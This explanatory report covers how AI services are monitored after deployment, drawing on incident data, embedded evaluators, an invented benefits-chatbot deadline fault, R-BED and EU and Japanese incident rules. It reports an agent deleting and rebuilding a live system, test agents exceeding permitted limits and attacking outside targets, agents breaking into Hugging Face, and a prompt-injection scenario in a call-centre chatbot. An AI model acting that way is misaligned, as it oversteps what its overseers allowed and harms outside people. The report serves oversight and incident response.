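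Even well-publicised incidents can be hard to interpret. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided to delete and rebuild a live system. They present it as an AI system causing disruption while working as designed, whereas Amazon blamed a person who had given the agent overly broad permissions. Both explanations can be true, but weighing them requires records of the agent's permissions and steps that only Amazon holds.

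Incident databases collect such cases in one place, where they are easy to find and compare. The AI Incident Database's entry on Waymo and the school buses reproduces a Reuters report. The press had learned of the case from the school district, which had detected it with cameras on its buses. Without the cameras, the database would probably have had much less to record. Databases are therefore better for spotting patterns among known incidents than for discovering new ones.

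Bollinger and colleagues describe their methods as exploratory and untested on real cases, because nobody has confirmed a loss of control. They do not claim that public information can detect one in real time or with high confidence. They regard the Observatory's hundreds of incidents as early signs of the problem. An easier finding to act on is that, as an agent proves useful, its operators review the work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. To detect this, an observer would have to record what the agent does and also what its operators do, which users rarely post.

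### Who holds the data

Understanding a service in open use requires three kinds of data. Integration data show where a model is in use, including which products contain it, in which version and with which tools, so an investigator who finds a fault in one product can tell which others to check. Application usage data show what people ask and what the service does. Incident data describe harm, near misses and complaints, but usage data are needed to judge whether 24 incidents are many or few.

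| Data | Example | Who holds it | What a public body can normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Which hospitals' note-taking software relies on a particular model | Model developers, cloud companies and the firms that build the product | Its own purchases, public procurement records and regulatory filings |
| Application use | Conversations, tool calls, and how often staff correct a draft | The firm that runs the application, and partly the model's developer | Records of services it runs itself, and summaries that companies publish |
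| Incidents | A wrong dose in a draft prescription | Users, operators, insurers, hospitals and police | Reports that a law requires, complaints, press coverage and public databases |

For driverless taxis, Waymo holds nearly everything in the first two rows because it owns the cars, writes the software and employs or hires the remote helpers. It is unusual for one company to hold so much. In a hospital, one firm may supply the model, another the application and a third the patient-record system, and only the doctors know what they did with the output.

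Companies may not have thought of all the ways people use their models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Records of use are the natural place to look for what such a list would have missed, even if only the company can read them.

Some regulators can demand more information once they suspect a problem. NHTSA can order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. It used this kind of power in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December that questioned Waymo about its software and any similar incidents, with a deadline of 20 January. The letter came more than two months after the incident in Atlanta. Such case-by-case demands help a regulator explain a fault it already knows about, but it needs a regular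 supply of data or its own instruments to find unknown faults.

A public body has the most freedom to observe an AI service when it buys or runs the service itself. A ministry that buys a chatbot for its staff can require access to the logs in the contract, and one that runs its own service, as Japan's government does with GENAI, already has them. A public body can also ask a hospital or school to count outcomes independently, as Austin's schools did with their buses. These arrangements reveal little about how the public uses commercial chatbots at home.

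### Objections to wider access

Companies have serious reasons to refuse to share chat records with officials. Conversations can identify people even after software removes their names, because someone may describe a rare illness, a small village and a lawsuit in the same message. Users who learned that officials could read their chats might stop asking about health, immigration or abuse, and some of the people who most need help would lose it. The records would also become less representative.

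Logs can reveal trade secrets, such as the instructions a company gives its model and the rules for its filters. An attacker could use these details to get around the filters. Companies also worry that outsiders will find something embarrassing or unlawful and that a court will force them to disclose it.

Secrecy has made the Waymo investigations harder for outsiders to check. In the case of the child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's replies leaves blank the answer on how the company identifies and maps school zones. Without that answer and the total number of school-bus incidents, which is also withheld, researchers cannot check whether NHTSA and Waymo have drawn reasonable conclusions. NHTSA can still read the full answers, so a company can keep information from the public without keeping it from a regulator.

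One way to reduce the conflict is to have investigators work where the data is held. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Sensitive material can stay in the building, and evaluators can ask staff about anything odd the same day they notice it.

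To protect trade secrets, a company could supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated projects, restrict what they take out and make them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues would let the company remove narrowly defined sensitive information from a report but not findings it dislikes. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. Agreements made in advance would cover legal risks, including what happens if a court demands documents.

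METR, the evaluation organisation that ran the experiment with programmers, has tried this twice. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They could not question the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

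The first visit is good evidence that an outsider with inside access can find unknown faults quickly. The second shows that what an outsider can find depends heavily on the terms of access. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, but a company that volunteers can also set limits or withdraw.

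Their proposal focuses on AI companies' internal use of AI, where most of the records concern the company's own agents. Extending it to customers' conversations would put the privacy of millions of users at risk. Evaluators could run their searches on the company's computers and take away only totals for large groups, as Clio's analysts do. If a total looked wrong, they could ask for permission to read individual conversations. Like Clio's analysts, they would have difficulty detecting failures too rare to form a large group. For those failures, one complete conversation shared with the user's consent may be more useful than access to a million anonymous ones.

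## How findings change the service, the tests and the rules

A single conversation can reveal a fault, but somebody still has to find its cause, decide what to do about the service and make sure later tests cover the fault. The following example goes through those steps using an invented city, chatbot and figures.

### An invented example: the wrong deadline

A city council is trying out a benefits-advice chatbot in a testbed. Residents have 30 days to ask for a review of a benefits decision and 60 days to complain about how staff treated them. In the eighth week, a caseworker meets a woman who asked for a review too late. She had written to the chatbot, in her second language, that she wanted "to complain about the decision", and it had told her she had 60 days.

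The caseworker reports this to the person responsible for faults in the trial. Before anyone changes the chatbot, staff save the conversation, the model version, the chatbot's instructions and the documents it retrieved for its answer. Those documents include the page on complaints about staff but not the page on reviews. The word "complain" seems to have led the chatbot to the wrong procedure.

To reproduce the fault, staff send the woman's question 20 times and get the wrong deadline 13 times. They then write 200 pairs of questions. Each pair asks the same thing in the official wording and as a person writing in a second language might put it. The chatbot gives the wrong deadline for 2 of the official versions and 18 of the second-language versions, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

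These tests don't show how many residents received wrong advice, so staff turn to the trial's records. Of 40,000 sessions so far, 4,000 included a question about a deadline, and 600 of those were with people writing in a second language. Staff read all 600 and find 48 wrong deadlines, or 8%. They also read 600 of the other 3,400, chosen at random, and find 6, or 1%, which suggests about 34 among all 3,400. The total is then about 82 wrong deadlines, or 0.2% of the 40,000 sessions, so the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in a report on the chatbot's overall accuracy.

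The harm is serious because a resident who misses the deadline can lose months of income. Before the trial, the council set thresholds for each decision.

| Decision | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The 95% upper limit on the rate of wrong deadlines is no more than 0.5% in either language group | No |
| Restrict | The upper limit is above 0.5% in either group | Yes |
| Repair | At least 1% of checked deadlines are wrong in either group, or a resident loses money | Yes |
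| Withdraw | Wrong deadlines still reach residents after the restriction | No |

The same day, the council adds a filter to the chatbot, outside the model, that replaces any answer containing a deadline with the number of a telephone adviser. The filter applies to everyone, because software would often misjudge who is writing in a second language. At about 500 deadline questions a week and five minutes a call, the restriction takes up about 42 hours of advisers' time each week.

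The developer then changes the chatbot so that it asks which letter the resident has received before it gives a date. A colleague who did not work on the repair writes 600 new second-language questions, since the developer might have fitted the repair to the old ones. The chatbot gets one of them wrong, a much lower error rate than the earlier 8%. However, the upper limit on the error rate is still about 0.8%, so the filter stays on. The developer traces the error to an outdated letter template and corrects it. Another 600 new questions produce no errors, which lowers the limit to 0.5%. After the same check on 600 questions in the official wording, the council removes the filter.

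The 0.5% threshold is a judgement about acceptable harm. With 500 questions a week, it would still allow two or three wrong deadlines a week. Showing that the chatbot meets a 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 questions without an error, and the telephone advisers would have to cover for it in the meantime.

Staff add the 200 pairs to the tests they run after every update. In the risk list, they replace the general entry that the chatbot might give "inaccurate information" with a specific one, that it may confuse two procedures when a resident doesn't use the official term. This leads them to check housing and disability benefits too, and to test questions from people who dictate their messages or have difficulty writing.

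Finally, the council has to tell people what it found. The random sample was enough to decide what to do about the chatbot, but not to warn everyone affected, because about 28 wrong answers probably remain in the 2,800 conversations nobody has read. Staff read those too, contact the residents who gave permission, and accept late requests from anyone the chatbot misled. They also send the question pairs to the chatbot's supplier and to other councils that use it.

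### Which older test results still count

Before the trial, the council had tested the chatbot on questions about deadlines and found it 99% accurate. Those questions all used the official wording, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the chatbot is for people writing in a second language. The result could also become outdated when the supplier changes the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal published in November, sets out rules for deciding when such results no longer count.

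Risk-Based Evaluability Design (R-BED) takes a failure through six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. A team cannot record a stage as complete until it has met that stage's conditions. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the people who made a repair cannot verify it. To complete the last stage, the team must make at least one change to the evaluation, such as adding a scenario or cancelling an old result.

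To make cancelling practical, R-BED keeps a register of test results. Each entry records the exact configuration tested, when the result needs review, and which components it depends on, such as the model, the instructions or a filter. How a change affects a result then depends on the size of the change and how much the result relies on the changed component.

| The result's dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
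|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review the result | Repeat the test | Cancel the result |
| Relevant | No effect | Review the result | Repeat the test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review the result |

The council's 600 clean answers depend critically on the model. After a minor model update, the council would have to repeat the test before using the result to justify offering the chatbot to more residents. A major update would invalidate the result and leave the claim that the chatbot gives correct deadlines "unresolved", which Srivastava stresses does not mean safe. The council would then have to reconsider its permission for the chatbot, but a test of the telephone line could remain valid because that test does not depend on the model.

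R-BED has five possible decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate, or stop. In an invented case, Srivastava applies them to a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 25 times to force through a refund above the permitted amount and fail each time. The upper limit on the success rate is still 13.7%, above the 10% threshold set in advance, so the claim stays unresolved. After the company adds a check outside the model, an independent reviewer makes 60 attempts without success, which lowers the upper limit to 6%. The company may then run a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days, but may not release the agent fully, because it has no evidence from realistic operation that unauthorised refunds never go through.

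Cancelling only the affected results saves work, which matters if a supplier updates a model every few weeks. But the register works only if staff know about each change and list every dependency. Members of Japan's evaluation task force worried about suppliers that update components without notice. If staff missed such an update, no results would be cancelled. Many small patches could also add up to a large change, which R-BED does not model. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions, and that a record could satisfy all the method's rules while describing an unsafe system.

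### What official procedures require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, covers the same process in more general terms. The most relevant of its four functions here are Measure and Manage. Measure covers assessing risks and tracking them over time, as the council did when it reproduced the fault and counted cases. Manage covers deciding which risks to act on, responding to them and telling those affected. The other two, Govern and Map, cover responsibilities within the organisation and the setting in which it uses the system. Srivastava notes that frameworks of this kind describe what an organisation should achieve without specifying how a test result should lead to a decision. The council would therefore still have to choose the 0.5% figure itself.

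The EU's AI Act makes parts of the process compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers of these systems to have a monitoring plan and to set up and document post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. A July 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

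*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The 15-day and 10-day limits for real-world tests apply here too, as does a two-day limit for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

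The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could hide the cause. A rushed repair could otherwise destroy the evidence, which is why the invented council saved the chatbot's configuration first. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident.

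The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. For example, a council might see five missed deadlines as a local mistake, but an authority that receives similar reports from ten cities could look for a fault in the model they share.

The starting date is less clear than the time limits. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu gives as the start date for Article 73. The July amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not list new dates for Articles 72 and 73. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, dates the reporting duty from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028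 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The classification rules start to apply on the same dates. Both accounts can be right if Article 73 is already in force but has little practical effect until the law determines which systems are high-risk.

In the summer of 2026, companies were also still waiting for the final guidance on Article 73, which the Commission had to issue by August 2025 but published only as a draft that September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Some countries had not yet appointed all the authorities that would supervise AI systems.

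Even when the rules apply in full, they might not cover the invented chatbot. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess whether people are eligible for public benefits, but a chatbot that only explains deadlines may not be on it. If the chatbot did count as high-risk, lawyers would still have to decide whether the missed deadlines were a serious incident. They could be if giving worse advice to people writing in a second language breached discrimination law, which it might.

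Powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting system, for which the Commission published a template in November 2025. This system may also have gaps. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act required a report on the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face but may not require one for future incidents.

The July amendment gives the Commission's AI Office more power to follow up a report. With some exceptions, the office now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the office instead of a national authority. The office can enter premises, order a company to keep data and explain its system, and impose daily fines if the company refuses to comply. It can also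 make a company's promises of improvement legally binding.

### Japan's incident response guide

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AI セーフティ・インスティテュート) published *AI-IRS AI インシデントレスポンス・アプローチブック*, a guide to handling AI incidents, on 9 January 2026. The guide assumes that incidents will happen, because organisations cannot identify every risk of an AI system in advance. It defines an AI incident as unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical or safety standards and exceeds the risk an organisation or society will tolerate. This definition is broader than the EU's list of serious harms and could cover the wrong deadlines even if nobody had yet lost money.

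The guide adapts NIST's procedure for cybersecurity incidents, whose steps include preparation, detection, containment and, finally, learning lessons. It adds two measures of how well an organisation can respond. Observability is how well staff can see what the system did and why, and controllability is how precisely they can limit the damage.

| | Staff can limit the damage precisely | Staff cannot |
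|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see the cause** | They stop the faulty part and keep the rest running | They watch the fault continue |
| **Staff cannot see the cause** | They shut down more than necessary | They can neither explain the fault nor contain it |

The invented council was in the top left cell. It had stored the documents the chatbot retrieved, so staff could see that the chatbot had used the wrong page. If it had stored only the questions and answers, they could not have told whether the chatbot had used the wrong page, misread the right one or made the deadline up. Staff could also block answers about deadlines separately, so residents could still ask the chatbot about everything else.

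An imagined scenario in the guide shows what happens without either ability. An attacker hides an instruction in the documents used by a call-centre chatbot, which starts telling customers that all returns are free. The company that made the model says the model is normal, and the company that adapted it finds nothing wrong in its training records. The company running the call centre cannot tell who is responsible, so it suspends the chatbot. In the better version, software detects the altered document, switches to a clean copy and produces a report that all three companies use to prevent a repeat.

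The better version also relies on another AI system to analyse the incident and act on it. That could save time when a service handles thousands of customers an hour, but the second system can make mistakes too, as Philips found when its automatic judge rewarded inappropriate medical recommendations. The guide presents its scenarios as predictions. They give reasons for better records and finer controls, but they don't measure how much either would help.

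In Japan, evaluation findings currently feed into rules through guidance of this kind, including the healthcare guide from the institute's trials with businesses. The incident guide says that more detailed lessons from designing and running systems should go into later implementation guides and procedures, and its intended readers include officials who draft common rules. Guidance is quicker to revise than a law, which helps when the technology changes within months. But companies can ignore it, and a ministry would have to take up any finding that calls for a binding rule. Japan's plan assigns the new testbeds to the Cabinet Office and three ministries, so they would need to agree on which of them must respond to each finding.

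### When the test itself caused the incident

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had gone beyond their permitted limits during its tests and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of how a public testing body handled an unforeseen finding.

The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure models' cybersecurity skills. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. Staff had given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to find out what the models could do at their most capable. The public cannot use the models in that configuration.

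On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity, and found that the agent had acted against an outside target. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

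Over the following days, staff used software to search the records of all 122 runs and had experts read them. They identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a person outside the institute recognised the danger and refused to cooperate. The investigation found no resulting harm, though the institute acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

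Mythos 5 crossed the limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. Later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The five models with no recorded violations had only 44 runs between them, which by the rule of three is compatible with an average violation rate of up to about 7%. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

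Before publishing, the institute notified GitHub and other affected parties, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on its software platform. It released a public summary and a technical report, and said it was arranging an independent review by METR. It also began checking earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

The report openly describes how the institute contributed to the problem. Some tasks were set up wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. It also broke the rules in some runs that were set up correctly. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to target outsiders. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring raised the alert. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran, a gap that Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also noted.

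The institute had judged the risk of allowing internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Under R-BED's rules, a safety judgement that depends critically on the model would lapse after a major change of model, and staff would have to make it again.

The institute announced that staff must now justify internet access for its tests each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also building finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Other organisations reacted to similar incidents. Paubox (2026), a company blog on data security, reports that OpenAI will review how it assesses requests for internet access in outside testing and when such tests should stop. Irregular, a company that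 runs cybersecurity tests, said it had added safeguards to its testing environment.

A testbed connected to the outside world therefore needs its own risk list, separate from the one for the service it is testing. Cutting every connection would be safest, but it would remove the realism needed to reveal unexpected behaviour, and it is impossible in a trial with real users. For example, the council's chatbot could harm residents only because it was giving them real advice. The people running a trial can limit what the system can do, watch it live, and give a named person the power to stop it. They also have to renew these precautions when a more capable model arrives.

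### Have findings changed products or rules?

Documented changes are easiest to find where the organisation that discovered the problem also controlled what needed to change. The UK institute could rewrite its own test procedures, and in the AI Airlock, AutoMedica could add drug information to SmartGuideline. This public programme therefore led to a product improvement, although the change came before general release and addressed a gap the company had planned to look for. TORTUS AI's trial led to no change in its product.

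When the people who find a problem are not the ones who decide what to do about it, others have to pass the finding on. Austin's bus cameras influenced what happened to Waymo's taxis because a school district published its count and a federal regulator could demand answers. But the cameras were not part of an AI testbed, and Waymo had also found the fault itself.

Changes to rules are harder to attribute to specific findings. In May 2026, the European Commission reviewed the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and identified a possible gap for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. An amendment in July added a prohibition, which took effect on 2 December. The Future of Privacy Forum links the amendment to the review, but EU negotiators also reached political agreement on the amendment in May, so the review may have confirmed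 a decision already under way. The review was also a legal assessment, not a testbed report. The case does show that legislators can close a gap quickly once they agree that it exists.

A finding can fail to lead to change because nobody is responsible for acting on it. In Japan's call-centre scenario, each company checks its own component and considers the matter closed. In a country that hasn't appointed its AI authority, a company that wants to report a finding may not know where to send it. Before the trial starts, a testbed can reduce this risk by naming one person each at the testbed, the supplier and the regulator who must reply to a finding by a set date.

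Findings also disappear when nobody publishes them. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the public. The July amendment requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on violations and binding promises, and to name the company. But if a company fixes a fault before any formal decision, the fault can remain private.

A finding can also arrive after the next model has begun training, as with the goblin habit in OpenAI's models. If a public body takes a year to publish, its report may describe a product that is no longer sold, and the supplier can reply that the problem no longer exists. The invented council could check that claim the same afternoon by running its 200 question pairs on the new model. Other councils could do the same with any pairs it published.
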